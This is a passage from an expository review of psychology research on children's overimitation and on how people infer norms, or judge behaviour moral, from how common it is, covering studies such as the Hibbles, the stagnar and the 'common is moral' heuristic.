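Children in a laboratory may copy useless actions because they think the experimenter wants them to. To avoid this, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, placed a transparent puzzle box among the interactive exhibits at Edinburgh Zoo. While a real visitor stood nearby, a researcher posing as a visitor opened the box once, after some useless steps. The researcher laughed at the note inside, put it back and walked away.

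Of the 100 children and adults who saw a woman perform useless steps on a box and then opened it themselves, 84 performed some or all of those steps. Among 121 visitors who had not seen anyone use the box, 18 did. Adults copied about as much as children. All of them said afterwards that they had not known they were in an experiment.

The researchers did not assign visitors to the two groups entirely at random. Some visitors began using the box before the demonstration could start, and the researchers counted them in the group that saw no demonstration. These visitors may have been more inclined to work things out for themselves, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

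Whiten and colleagues argue that the visitors were not following a norm. They had seen only one person do it, once, so they had no evidence that it was common practice, and nobody had presented the actions as a lesson or a custom. The researchers think the visitors copied her because they assumed that what works for one person will probably work for another. That is reasonable at a science exhibit, even for an adult. The box was clear, but the tube that held the note was not, and removing a bolt might well have released something.

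It is less certain that people need such cues to infer a rule. Some three-year-olds in the junk experiment protested after just watching a stranger, though they had already practiced correcting the puppet. The zoo study can't settle this, because the researchers did not ask visitors why they removed the bolt or what they would think of someone who left it in place. It does show that people can overimitate without being taught or watched.

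### Do children object when someone skips the step?

The norm explanation predicts that children will object when someone else leaves out the useless action, which the other three explanations do not obviously predict. In 2012, Kenward had preschool children and a puppet watch an adult perform a task that included a useless step. When the puppet left the step out, children often protested. Froese and Leavens (2014) point out in *The direct perception hypothesis* that they did so even after the puppet had reached the goal without it. Whiten and colleagues list other studies that found the same kind of protest, including one by Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy in 2013.

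A child who thought the step was necessary should have changed their mind when the puppet succeeded without it, and one who only wanted to be like the adult had no obvious reason to care what the puppet did. The protests favor the norm explanation over both of these alternatives, but they don't establish it, because protests are as ambiguous here as in the daxing game.

Kenward's procedure may also have led children to infer a rule. In the warm-up, children practiced doing what an adult had done and correcting a puppet's mistakes. Before the main task, the adult told the child and the puppet to watch. Whiten and colleagues regard these as signals that the adult was about to show how the task ought to be done. On that view, the study shows that children can treat a useless step as a rule when an adult presents it as a lesson, but it doesn't show how often they do so otherwise.

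Kenward acknowledged that the children might have meant "should" only as practical advice about reaching the goal. The puppet's success makes this reading less likely, though a child might think the puppet was just lucky.

Other experiments vary how much the actions look like a custom. Hoehl and colleagues cite two studies in which children often copied useless actions that an adult performed after reaching the goal, or with no goal at all. Such actions can't be steps toward a result, so it is more natural to interpret them as a ritual or a rule. Children also copy more faithfully when an adult describes the actions as a custom, or when several people perform them at the same time. Froese and Leavens quote a child in this line of work who explained, "I had to do it the way they did it." They argue that children copy actions whose purpose they can't see because those actions are the most likely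 to be conventions.

Seeing two adults cooperate does not seem to make children more likely to copy a useless step. Rizvanović, Király and Sebanz (2025), in *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation*, expected that 101 children aged three to six would copy such a step more if two adults opened a box together, because a joint action might look more like a shared custom. However, 49 percent copied it after a joint demonstration and 58 percent after one by a single adult, a difference that was not significant. The two adults barely interacted, so the children may not have seen the demonstration as a joint activity. The box was also made of wood, which made it harder for children to tell that the step was useless.

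### Overimitation in other cultures

Most of this research comes from Europe, North America and Australia, but children elsewhere overimitate too. In 2010, Nielsen and Tomaselli found overimitation in Bushman children aged two to 13 in the Kalahari, where it also increased with age. It starts later in some places, though. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* (Frick, Clément and Gruber, 2017) cites a study by Berl and Hewlett of the Aka and Ngandu peoples of the Congo Basin, which found that children without formal schooling overimitated only from about the age of seven.

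Perhaps school teaches children to treat an adult's demonstration as a lesson to reproduce in full. If so, some overimitation reflects a learned expectation about adults and tasks. But children with and without schooling differ in many other ways, so comparing them provides only suggestive evidence.

Frick and colleagues compared 208 schoolchildren aged 5 to 12 from a French city and rural Serbia. The children had to get a small bucket out of a jar with a pipe cleaner. Some of those who failed then watched an adult wrap a string around the jar, which did nothing, and bend the pipe cleaner into a hook. About a third also wrapped the string, with similar results in both countries. This rate is lower than in many puzzle-box studies, perhaps because the string was clearly separate from the useful tool. Boys copied more than girls, but neither Marsh and colleagues nor Schleihauf and Hoehl found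 a difference between the sexes.

Children in Borroloola, a remote town in northern Australia, copied useless actions more faithfully than children in the city of Brisbane. In both places, it made no difference whether the model had behaved well or badly beforehand. The actions were clearly non-functional, so the study gives little support to the idea that children consider a model's character when they can see that a step is useless.

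Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, warn against drawing general conclusions from such comparisons. Studies differ in who demonstrates, what reward children expect and how the experimenter answers their questions. Most use a task with a visible result, while many rituals have none. Researchers also often give a child the same score for tapping a box once as for tapping it three times. Many customs depend on details like how deeply to bow in Japan or the order of actions in a prayer, so this scoring could miss the kind of copying that a rule would require.

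### Which copying reflects a rule?

The evidence for norm inference is strongest when a child knows that a step is useless, performs it anyway and objects when someone else leaves it out. Some children in the protest studies come close to this. The children who pressed a button on the marble box and stopped after seeing a shorter way were more likely making a provisional guess about how the box worked. When copying depends on which adult is in the room, a wish to get along with that person may be enough to explain it. Hoehl and colleagues likewise conclude that no single mechanism accounts for overimitation. Researchers have not established how much of it is due to norms, and the share probably varies with the task.

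Suppose a child taps the lid of a box twice before opening it, as an adult did. The child may think the tapping loosens the lid, may be copying everything for now, may be copying because they like the adult, or may believe that this is how people open such boxes. The child's actions would look the same in each case. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher has to change the situation, for example by showing that the lid opens without tapping, sending the adult away, or having a puppet skip the taps. Similarly, observing that a language model continues a pattern in its examples doesn't show why it does so.

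A child who doesn't copy may still have inferred a rule, since a child who knows the proper way to open a box may not bother when alone and in a hurry. Some of the children who tapped the lid in the study by Marsh and colleagues may also have thought tapping was part of the procedure, even though they called it silly.

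## When does "most of us do it" become "you should do it"?

In most of the protest and copying experiments, children watched one person, and it was often unclear whether they were thinking about a group. In another series of studies, researchers avoid this problem by telling children what a group usually does. They then describe a member who does something else and ask the children what they think of that behavior. Many young children say it is bad. Psychologists use the term "descriptive-to-prescriptive tendency" for judging that members of a group should do what the group usually does.

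### Hibbles and Glerks

Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2017), in *So It Is, So It Shall Be*, invented two groups, Hibbles and Glerks, that ate different kinds of berries, listened to different music and played different games. Because the groups were invented, no child could already know a rule about them. The behaviors were harmless, so there was no moral reason to prefer one to another. Nobody told the participants that either group cared how its members behaved.

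Participants then evaluated individuals who conformed to their group and others who did not, such as a Hibble eating the berries that Glerks usually eat. Children aged four to six, seven to nine and 10 to 13 rated nonconformity negatively, the older children less so, and adults did not share their judgments. In a second study, the pattern was the same whether the two groups were competing or cooperating, so the children were not just objecting to someone who sided with a rival.

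Some of the children gave rules as their reasons. In BOLD's *Children are little conformists by nature*, Roberts quotes one as saying, "Hibbles are not supposed to play with that!" A child who says this has made a false norm inference, taking a regularity for a rule that nobody mentioned. The experimenters may have encouraged this, because an adult who introduces two groups only by what each one eats or plays gives a child some reason to think that the difference matters.

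It is harder to tell whether the children also thought the rule was a good one, since "not supposed to" may only describe the rule. Roberts reports a later result that comes closer to unwarranted endorsement. When a group typically did something harmful, such as stomping on animals, children were somewhat accepting of a member who did it too. But they may have thought only that this member was less to blame than someone who had never seen it done, not that the practice was right.

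Roberts calls the tendency an intuitive bias because children's immediate response to nonconformity is disapproval. Children who are encouraged to think carefully about whether nonconformity is unacceptable become more tolerant. If they had a settled belief that group members must conform, thinking about it should make less difference.

### A pattern in a group or in a person

The third study by Roberts and colleagues tested whether any pattern would produce the same disapproval. Some children heard "Hibbles listen to this kind of music." Others heard about individuals, as in "This one listens to this kind of music," and then saw characters who behaved differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, children who heard about individuals were less negative and more likely to say that a character could listen to whatever music it wanted.

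This seems to conflict with the junk experiment, in which some three-year-olds objected after seeing one stranger do one thing, but the two tasks differ in several ways. The children in the junk experiment saw an odd way of handling an object, which they could easily take for the proper method. The children in the Hibble study heard a description instead. Music and food are also matters of taste, and even young children know that people like different things. A child who hears that one person likes a certain kind of music can easily explain this by personal taste rather than a rule. That explanation is less likely when the description covers a whole group.

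The studies also measured children's disapproval differently. In the junk experiment nobody asked the children anything, so a child had to feel strongly enough to interrupt a puppet. In the Hibble studies a researcher asked every child for a judgment. Asking makes shy children less likely to go unnoticed, but it may also prompt disapproval that a child would never have expressed otherwise. The Hibble results therefore can't show how often children enforce a group's habits unprompted, and the junk experiment probably underestimates how many children see a rule.

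Adults may still treat what is common as right, even though they were tolerant in the Hibble study. Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, cites a survey in which people from 30 European countries rated questionable behaviors such as casual sex and paying cash to avoid taxes. The more common they thought a behavior was, the more justifiable they found it. This is only a correlation, and people may assume a behavior is common because they approve of it. But it suggests that adults' answers about berries in an imaginary group are a poor guide to how they judge the customs around them.

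### China, and groups that share beliefs

Roberts and colleagues repeated the Hibble experiment in China and found that Chinese children also disapproved of nonconformity, more strongly than American children had. Roberts writes that children are relatively more accepting of nonconformity in cultures that emphasize individuality and self-expression. Comparing two countries can't establish this cultural explanation, since Chinese and American children differ in many other ways. But the replication makes it unlikely that the tendency is unique to American upbringing.

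In most of these studies, the groups differed in what they did. Roberts, Ho and Gelman (2021), in *Should Individuals Think Like Their Group?*, asked whether children also expect group members to think alike. Their three preregistered studies had 303 participants in total, both adults and children aged four to nine. The groups' shared beliefs were about matters of fact in one study, opinions in another and ideology in the third.

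Participants tended to disapprove of individuals whose beliefs differed from their group's, but the younger children did so only for opinions. They did not hold individuals to the group's view on facts or ideologies, and the researchers suggest that they cared more about whether those beliefs were true. So even at the age when disapproval over berries is strongest, children can set aside what a group thinks if they have another standard to judge by. They have no such standard for berries and music, so they can rely only on what the group does.

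### Is it wrong for an animal to be unusual?

People have good reasons to care whether others conform to their group. Members who act alike cooperate more easily, and someone who ignores the group's customs may be unreliable. If children objected to nonconformity only for reasons like these, we would expect them not to object to an unusual animal.

Foster-Hanson, Roberts and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development* with 747 participants, again children aged four to nine and adults. They invented kinds of animals and groups of people, then showed participants a member doing something untypical of its kind or group. Children said this was wrong for both the animals and the people.

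The result counts against the idea that the tendency is specifically social. Children seem to expect members of a category to match the category, and they apply this expectation to people partly because they sort people into categories. Participants' judgments also depended on how far they saw the pictured individuals as representative of a coherent category. This fits the contrast between "Hibbles" and "this one", because a few separate individuals do not make up a category.

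The study shows that children judge people and animals similarly, but they may not mean the same thing by "wrong" in each case. A child who says it is wrong for an animal to eat an unusual food may mean that the food is bad for it or that something is the matter with the animal, rather than that it has broken a rule. Some children may also have judged the invented animals as if they were people, since many animals in children's books talk, wear clothes and get into trouble for misbehaving.

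Other research on how people think about animals suggests that young children's idea of what is normal already includes an idea of what is best. In *Is the most representative skunk the average or the stinkiest?*, Foster-Hanson and Rhodes studied 669 people aged five to adult. Young children tended to choose extreme animals, such as the fastest cheetah, as the most representative of their kind. A child who thinks this way will consider an average cheetah a poor example of a cheetah, even though average cheetahs are more common.

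But children who idealize a category do not always condemn the members that fall short. *How Cultural Input Shapes The Development Of Idealized Biological Prototypes* (Foster-Hanson, Ziska and Rhodes, 2025) reports a study in which children expected the features that work best for an animal to be more common than other features, but did not explicitly disapprove of animals that lacked them. The researchers conclude that the children could tell how things are from how they should be, but were mistaken about how things are. This mistake is closer to idealized description than to unwarranted endorsement.

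### What "Hibbles eat these berries" tells a child

"Hibbles eat these berries" is a generic sentence. It describes a kind without specifying how many of its members eat the berries. As *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* (2025) explains, a single boy who doesn't play with trucks refutes "All boys play with trucks", but "Boys play with trucks" remains true.

This makes generics well suited to supporting a rule. "Hibbles eat these berries" can still be true when one Hibble eats something else, so a child who hears it may naturally see that Hibble as at fault. If the child had heard that *all* Hibbles eat them, the exception would show that the speaker was mistaken. Like the generic, a rule still holds when someone breaks it.

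Generics also lead children to think that a pattern is not an accident. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, taught 240 American children aged four to nine about a new social category, using generic sentences about either biological or cultural properties. The six- to nine-year-olds attributed the biological properties to the members' inborn nature and the cultural ones to upbringing, while the four- and five-year-olds tended to attribute both kinds to upbringing. These results conflict with psychologists' frequent assumption that generics make children think of a property as inborn.

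Noyes and Keil did not ask whether members *ought* to have the properties. But if a young child thinks Hibbles eat certain berries because other Hibbles brought them up to, the child could easily conclude that Hibbles expect this of one another, since people usually teach their children to do what they expect of them. If the child reasons this way, the mistake is about a social fact, what Hibbles expect of one another, as it may have been with the snail shell.

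People don't seem to treat a feature as a norm just because it is common. Adults and children as young as four think something is wrong with a dog that doesn't bark, but not with a dog that doesn't wear a collar, although most dogs wear one. They regard barking as part of being a dog and the collar as something owners add. A child who hears a generic sentence about an unfamiliar group has to guess which kind of feature it describes.

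The Hibble studies do not show how much of the effect is due to the generic wording. "Hibbles listen to this kind of music" is generic and also names a group, unlike "This one listens to this kind of music," so either difference could have made children less tolerant. The tea-party experiment by Li and colleagues had the same problem.

### When a group praises what it does not do

The Hibbles never reacted to the member who ate the wrong berries. In ordinary life, a child can often see both what a group does and how it responds to someone who acts differently. In *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children*, Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker (2014) varied the response to test whether children follow the group's actions or its reactions.

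In Australia, 44 three-year-olds watched videos of adults taking toys out of three unfamiliar devices. Four adults used one method, and then a fifth used another. The group's method included inefficient steps and took more than three times as long on average, so that children would have a reason to prefer the fifth adult's. In one condition, the group smiled and one member said, "Yes, that's a great way to do it!" In another, they frowned and he said, "No, that's not how you do it!" In a third, they did not react. The experimenter then told the child to play with the device "however you like".

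Nearly all the children began with the group's method. They did so on an average of 2.91 of the three devices when the group had praised the fifth adult, 2.81 when it had disapproved and 2.45 when it had stayed neutral. These differences were not statistically significant. The children who heard praise for the quicker method tried it least often, the opposite of what we would expect if the reactions had guided them.

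In a fourth condition, three adults each used the slow method once, and the lone adult used the quick one three times. The children still chose the group's method first on an average of 2.18 devices, so they were not just copying whichever action they had seen most often.

Turner and colleagues conclude that children prefer to follow what a group does over what it approves of. The experiment is a weak test of that claim. When the group frowned at the fifth adult, its actions and its reaction both favored the slow method, so they did not conflict. When it praised the fifth adult, it did not say that its own method was bad, so a child could reasonably have thought that both were fine. The slow method was also so popular when nobody reacted that disapproval could hardly have made it more so, especially with only 11 children in each condition. The researchers also acknowledge that copying does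 not reveal what the children thought of either method. A child who thought the quick method was excellent might still have wanted to try the one that four people had used.

Other experiments suggest that onlookers' reactions can affect whether children copy a majority. Evans and colleagues (2018) found that children aged four to six tended to copy a majority, but not when its action was useless. In *When does it pay to follow the crowd?* (2021), Evans, Burdett and colleagues showed four- and six-year-olds a majority that performed useless actions and a minority that left them out. Children copied the useless actions far more when onlookers approved of the majority and disapproved of the minority. In this experiment, the children had a good reason not to follow the majority, so approval could have more effect. Because the onlookers praised one method and criticized the other, it is unclear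 which reaction made the difference.

### Does a majority bind everyone?

A child who copies a majority may believe only that the majority is probably right. *Is the majority always right?* (2023) tested whether children also think that others have to follow the majority. Hardecker, Vreden and Alcan showed 180 German children aged four and five a box with three colored tubes. In videos, other children of the same age dropped balls into the tubes. One group of participants saw three children all use the same tube. A second group also saw a dissenter put three balls into a different tube, and a third group saw two children use different tubes.

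Three puppets had slept through the videos. Each then announced which tube it would use, and each chose a different one. Finally, the child had a turn. Each row of the table describes 60 children.

| What the child saw | Protested at least once | Chose the majority's tube | Chose a lone child's tube | Chose a tube nobody had used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous majority | 16 | 47 | – | 13 |
| Majority and a dissenter | 18 | 23 | 29 | 8 |
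| Two children who differed | 8 | – | 50 | 10 |

Children who had seen a unanimous majority protested more when a puppet chose one of the other tubes than when it chose the majority's. Hardecker and colleagues infer that these children took the majority's behavior as a norm for everyone. Although most of them copied the majority, only about a quarter ever protested. Protests against choosing an unused tube also did not differ significantly between this condition and the one without a majority.

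The instructions make it hard to say what the protests meant. The experimenter had told the children that they would get a surprise if everybody put the ball into "the correct color", so the children already knew there was a right answer and used the majority to work out what it was. They also had a personal reason to correct a puppet that got it wrong, because its mistake would lose them the surprise. The researchers acknowledge that the wording may have raised the level of protest, but point out that they used the same wording in all three conditions.

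When there was a single dissenter, the children's protests no longer favored the majority, and slightly more children copied the dissenter than the majority. Hardecker and colleagues tried to classify each child by looking at their protests, advice to the puppets and own choice together, but most children gave too little information. Of the rest, seven treated the dissenter as right and the majority as wrong, four did the opposite, and three taught the puppets that both tubes were correct. Perhaps a child who puts three balls into the same tube, regardless of what others do, seems to know the game.

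## Why do people slide from common to right?

When a child hears that Hibbles eat one kind of berry and then says that a Hibble should not eat another, the child has added a "should" that the experimenter did not say. Psychologists have three main explanations for this. People may explain a common practice in a way that makes it seem fitting. They may think in terms of what is "normal", which already includes some idea of what is good. Or they may rely on a rule of thumb that common behavior is moral. These explanations are compatible, and they bear on a dispute about whether humans inherit a mental mechanism for learning norms.

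### Why roses?

The custom of giving roses on Valentine's Day has more to do with trade than with the obvious reason, that roses are beautiful. Tworek and Cimpian (2016) explain in *Why Do People Tend to Infer "Ought" From "Is"?* that as the holiday became popular, businesses needed a flower they could import in bulk from countries with milder weather in February.

The obvious answer is an example of inherence bias, the tendency to explain a pattern by the nature of the things in it and to overlook history or circumstance. Tworek and Cimpian attribute the bias to memory. When people think of roses, the flower's look and smell come to mind before any facts about who sells it. The researchers argue that this can lead people to a "should" in four steps:

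1. People notice that roses are the usual gift.
2. They settle for the first plausible explanation, which is that roses are beautiful.
3. This makes the custom seem inevitable, since it is hard to imagine people giving anything else.
4. If roses are the obvious choice, it seems good to give them, and people conclude that they should.

Someone who knows about the import trade is less likely to reach the third step, because they can see that another flower could easily have become the custom. Tworek and Cimpian don't claim that each step always follows from the one before. People who think of the beauty of roses could also remember that many other things are beautiful, but the researchers think such alternatives rarely occur to people who answer without much thought.

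A person who reasons this way gets from "is" to "ought" indirectly, by assuming that people customarily give roses because roses are beautiful. Beauty is a reason to give roses, even if nobody else does. But the person is mistaken in thinking that it explains the custom, and this mistake makes the custom seem better founded than it is.

Tworek and Cimpian tested the idea in five studies with 629 participants. In the first, 122 adults rated inherent explanations, such as the claim that toothpaste is flavored with mint because of something about mint. They also read passages about common practices, such as one saying that 94 percent of Americans eat pizza, and rated whether each practice was good or as it should be. Those who favored inherent explanations tended to approve of the practices more (r = .30). Education, intelligence, political views and belief in a just world did not account for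 the correlation.

The correlation was stronger, at .45, among 80 children aged four to seven, who judged facts such as money being green. Some of the questions about explanation came close to asking about norms, which may have raised the figure. One was whether it would be okay to stop putting candles on birthday cakes if everyone agreed. But the correlation was still significant when the researchers used only the children's ratings of explanations.

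Tworek and Cimpian tested whether people who favor inherent explanations simply tend to agree with positive statements. They asked 112 adults about both common practices, such as giving roses on Valentine's Day, and uncommon ones, such as giving sweaters. Inherence bias predicted approval only of the common practices. A preregistered replication with 168 more people confirmed this difference. They did not find it in another study, where the two kinds of practices were closer in how common they were.

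The last two studies are the most informative, because the researchers changed people's explanations and measured the effect. In one, 267 adults filled in a questionnaire, which for half of them consisted of strongly worded historical explanations, for example that paper and money are rectangular only by historical accident. These participants then rated common practices 5.45 on average on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.78 for the others (d = 0.27, about a quarter of a standard deviation).

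In the other study, 48 children aged four to seven heard explanations for six familiar facts. Some children heard that brides wear white because white is really bright, while others heard that an important queen once wore white and everyone copied her. On a scale from 0 to 1, the children's approval averaged .74 for facts with an inherent explanation and .66 for facts with a historical one (d = 0.36). Most of their approval remained when they heard that a custom was an accident of history, so inherence bias probably explains only part of why children treat what is common as right.

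The adults' questionnaire also made people more wary of their first thoughts in general, as Tworek and Cimpian acknowledge. That wariness may have made participants less approving, whatever they thought about a practice's origins. The children's study is less open to this objection because each child heard both kinds of explanation.

The weakest part of the research is the scale for measuring "ought" judgments. Its reliability, or how closely answers to its different questions go together, was only .58 to .63, and researchers usually look for at least .7. Random noise in a scale tends to hide correlations, so it is unlikely to have produced the ones found. A more serious concern is that the questions may have measured something other than "ought" judgments. A person who says it is "good" that so many Americans eat pizza may just like pizza. The study of roses and sweaters came closer to measuring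 an "ought", because participants rated whether people should give each gift and whether doing so was wrong or right.

### What is a normal stagnar?

People also use the word "normal" both for what is usual and for what is as it should be. In *Normality* (2017), Bear and Knobe asked 92 adults about 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. Each participant estimated either the average, the ideal or a normal amount. The table shows four of the results.

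| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television watched per day | 4.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Lies told per week | 24.3 | 2.8 | 8.4 |
| Percentage of students who cheat on an exam | 34.6 | 3.5 | 16.0 |
| Minutes a doctor is late for an appointment | 17.8 | 4.0 | 18.5 |

For 14 of the 20 quantities, the normal amount was between the average and the ideal. Bear and Knobe conclude that people have a single notion of the normal that combines the two. The doctor's lateness is one of the six exceptions, and the researchers accept that something else must also affect what people call normal.

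These answers don't show that ideals *cause* people to change their view of what is normal. To test that, Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool called a "stagnar", so nobody could have an opinion about it beforehand. They showed 302 adults pictures of 100 stagnars, each for one second. Some participants saw mostly short stagnars, and others saw mostly long ones. Each picture came with a grade from A to F for how good that stagnar was for hunting, based on how close its length was to an ideal chosen at random for each participant. The average and the ideal could therefore vary independently.

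Participants then used a slider to make a stagnar of "normal" length. The lengths they chose depended on both the average length they had seen (with a standardized weight of 0.23) and the ideal length (0.32). A control group made an "average" stagnar instead. Their choices followed the average more closely (0.50) and moved slightly away from the ideal (-0.17). Only the participants who had to show what was normal moved toward the ideal, so the grades had not simply distorted people's memory of the lengths.

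In a second version, 385 adults rated stagnars as small or large. The length at which they stopped calling a stagnar small also depended on both the average and the ideal. The researchers disclosed that they checked the data after 150 participants, found no significant effect of the ideal, and then recruited more people. Adding participants after such a check makes a false positive more likely, although the final effect was strong.

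Bear and Knobe suggest that blending the usual and the good into one notion of "normal" could explain the Hibble results. On this account, a child who hears what Hibbles eat learns what is normal for Hibbles, so a Hibble who eats something else seems to be doing something bad. Adults may be better at separating the usual from the good, which would explain why they tolerated the unusual Hibble.

But the stagnar experiments tested the opposite direction. People learned what was ideal, and this changed what they called normal. Bear and Knobe say their studies did not address whether learning what is normal changes what people judge to be ideal. The grades also measured usefulness for hunting, so the experiments involved neither rules nor morality. And people may store the average and the ideal separately, combining them only when someone asks what is normal. The control group's answers show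 that adults can report the average without being drawn toward the ideal. Researchers have since asked language models the same kinds of questions.

### A shortcut from common to moral

A simpler possibility is that people treat being common as a sign of being moral. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) used an implicit association test, which measures how readily people pair concepts when sorting words quickly, and found that people strongly associate "common" with "moral". In further experiments, participants inferred that common behavior was expected and that expected behavior was common. They also confused how common a behavior was with whether it was expected when recalling this information, and learning how common a behavior was affected their own moral judgments.

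People could learn from experience to associate common behavior with right behavior. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports ratings of 150 everyday behaviors in particular situations. The more common people thought a behavior was, the more appropriate they rated it (r = .84). This may be because people follow norms, because they approve of whatever is common, or both. If people usually do what others approve of, commonness is a useful clue to approval, though it would be a much poorer guide to what is right.

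Lindstrom, Jangard and colleagues (2018), in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*, tested the shortcut in nine experiments. According to Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017), participants watched other people play a public goods game. Each player received money and could keep it or invest it to benefit the whole group. The researchers varied how common generous and selfish choices were. After each round, participants judged whether the choices were morally right and whether the players deserved a penalty.

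Participants judged generosity to be more moral than selfishness, but they judged both to be more moral and less deserving of punishment when they were common. They also judged common behavior more quickly, as we might expect if they were using commonness as a shortcut. In computer simulations, Lindstrom and colleagues found that moral norms in a population using this shortcut stay stable for a while and then change suddenly, as real norms sometimes do.

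Judging selfishness more leniently when it is common may not be a mistake. A player who keeps the money takes advantage of the others if they all invest, but may only be avoiding being taken advantage of if none of them do. Bicchieri's definition of a social norm allows for this, since people who accept such a norm prefer to follow it only if enough others do. The result for generosity is harder to explain this way, because investing when few others do is a greater sacrifice and so might seem to deserve more praise.

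*People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest figures for how far learning how common a behavior is moves people's judgments of it. The paper reports six studies with 2,671 participants in total. In five of the studies, adults rated behaviors such as talking in a library, cheating on a test, stealing a coworker's lunch and wearing socks with sandals. After some trivia questions, they learned that either 80 or 20 percent of the people in the scenario did it, and rated the behavior again. The table gives the average change in standard deviations.

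| What participants rated | After hearing that 80 percent do it | After hearing that 20 percent do it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether other people approve | +0.81 | -0.16 |
| How moral others think it is | +0.47 | -0.11 (not significant) |
| How moral they think it is themselves | +0.007 (not significant) | -0.08 |
| How likely they would be to do it | +0.08 | -0.12 |

When participants heard that a behavior was common, they concluded that other people approved of it, but on average they hardly changed their own moral views. They were mainly inferring what others thought, so if they were wrong, their error was a false norm inference rather than unwarranted endorsement.

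The average combines different results for different kinds of behavior. When participants heard that a behavior was common, they became slightly more accepting of it if it was unfair or unconventional, such as cheating on a test or talking in a library, but not if it was harmful, such as stealing a lunch. This fits Bicchieri's view that people's commitment to moral norms, unlike social ones, does not depend on what others do. But people with firm opinions about theft also have less reason to change them after reading one sentence. Participants had also given their first ratings only minutes earlier, and may have wanted to be consistent. The table covers only behaviors that people generally regard as negative, because ratings of the positive ones were already too high to rise much.

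People seem to rely more on frequency when they don't already have a strong opinion. In *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences*, participants read about good, neutral and bad behaviors. They judged a behavior more morally acceptable when a larger number of different people did it, but in the main experiment the effect was significant only for neutral behaviors. The number of people also mattered more than the number of demonstrations to the three-year-olds in the Australian experiment.

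Having another source of moral guidance may also matter. In a survey of more than 35,000 people in 31 countries, less religious people associated what is common with what is moral more strongly than more religious people did (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2021, *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people*). Perhaps religious people more often judge by a standard that doesn't depend on what others do, but we can't tell from a survey whether religion is the cause.

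People also expect the shortcut to depend on whose behavior is common. In Goldring and Heiphetz's *Sensitivity to Ingroup and Outgroup Norms*, participants expected a character to see a behavior as particularly moral if it was common in the character's own group. How common it was in another group made no difference. This shows how people think others reason, which may not be how they reason themselves.

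### Do humans inherit a mechanism for norms?

None of these explanations requires a part of the mind that deals only with norms. People explain all sorts of patterns by the nature of things, and they have an idea of a normal stagnar. But in a 2006 chapter, the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich argued that humans have such a part, and that it evolved because norms are important for cooperation.

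*Rethinking Norm Psychology*, by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, describes and criticizes a model with two main components. An acquisition mechanism, which operates automatically from early childhood, detects behavior that indicates a norm, works out what the norm requires, and passes that rule to an execution mechanism. The execution mechanism stores the rules, detects violations, and motivates the person to follow the rules and punish violations. In this model, both mechanisms are innate, but the rules are learned and vary between cultures.

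Sripada and Stich pointed out that every society has norms, that norms affect survival and reproduction, and that children respond to them early and without being taught. People also follow norms when they have nothing to gain, for example by tipping in a restaurant they will never visit again.

Heyes replies that none of this shows the mechanisms are innate. All societies face similar problems of cooperation and may have found similar solutions. Importance doesn't show innateness either, since reading is important but too recent for humans to have evolved a mechanism for it. Early development would be good evidence only if children knew more about norms than they could have learned by that age. Adults constantly reveal what they approve of through emotional reactions and casual remarks, even when they don't intend to teach. By the time three-year-olds correct a puppet, they have had plenty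 of chances to learn from this.

In Heyes's account, people learn norms partly through general processes that other animals share, such as learning from reward and punishment. In childhood, they also learn through conversation and other social interaction to reason explicitly about norms. Heyes calls this ability a "cognitive gadget", a specialized mental skill, like reading, that people inherit through culture.

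Brain studies give this account some support. When people learn that others disagree with their rating of a face or a piece of music, brain areas that process punishment become active. Heyes acknowledges that a defender of innate mechanisms could object that these studies concern what a group likes, not what it requires. A dedicated mechanism for norms might also use the brain's general system for reward and punishment, so activity in that system doesn't rule one out. But children also disapprove of unusual animals, which is harder to explain with a mechanism that responds only to social rules.

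Heyes also argues from people's confusion of the common with the right:

1. In Sripada and Stich's model, behavior that shows what people require or forbid activates the acquisition mechanism, and only the rules it infers enter the store.
2. If so, information about what is merely common might influence very young children, or adults who have to answer quickly, but it should not skew judgments about what is allowed throughout life.
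3. In fact, it influences the judgments of both children and adults.
4. Therefore, either humans have no innate mechanism that deals only with norms, or they have one that works badly because irrelevant information keeps affecting it.

The conclusion leaves room for an innate mechanism, though not a very good one. The third premise is also weaker for adults than for children. Heyes supports it with the Hibble experiments, the survey of 30 European countries and the stagnar study. But adults did not share the children's disapproval of unusual Hibbles, the survey found only a correlation, and the stagnar study measured the effect of ideals on what people call normal. The game experiments by Lindstrom and colleagues are better evidence for the premise, but Deutchman and colleagues found that adults' own moral views barely changed when they heard that a behavior was common.

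The first premise is also open to doubt. A mechanism for detecting norms could reasonably treat common behavior as one sign of a norm, since people often do what others require of them. Participants in the study by Deutchman and colleagues changed their beliefs about other people's approval far more than they changed their own moral views. Both an innate mechanism that used frequency as a clue and general learning from experience would produce this result, so it does not support one explanation over the other.

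Heyes notes that a defender of innate mechanisms might say the acquisition mechanism uses a more general inherited tendency to copy the majority. Heyes regards this as a retreat, because such a tendency would affect all social learning, not just the learning of norms.

The other reply is that natural selection could have favored a tendency to infer too many rules, if our ancestors lost more by missing a real rule than by obeying an imaginary one. Heyes calls this a "fudge" unless its defenders specify the conditions under which the tendency was adaptive and show that people today make the mistake under similar conditions. Defenders could test the reply by predicting that people infer more rules where breaking one would bring worse consequences, for example among strangers who punish newcomers harshly. Confirming this would not show that the tendency is innate, because people could learn the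 same caution from being scolded a few times for breaking rules they didn't know about.

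## When is it reasonable to infer a rule from behavior?

Whether people inherit a mechanism for learning norms or build one from experience, they can infer rules from good evidence or poor evidence. Bayes' theorem helps distinguish the two. It gives the probability that a group has a rule, using the learner's estimates of how likely the observed behavior would be with and without that rule.

### Putting numbers on the noon lunch

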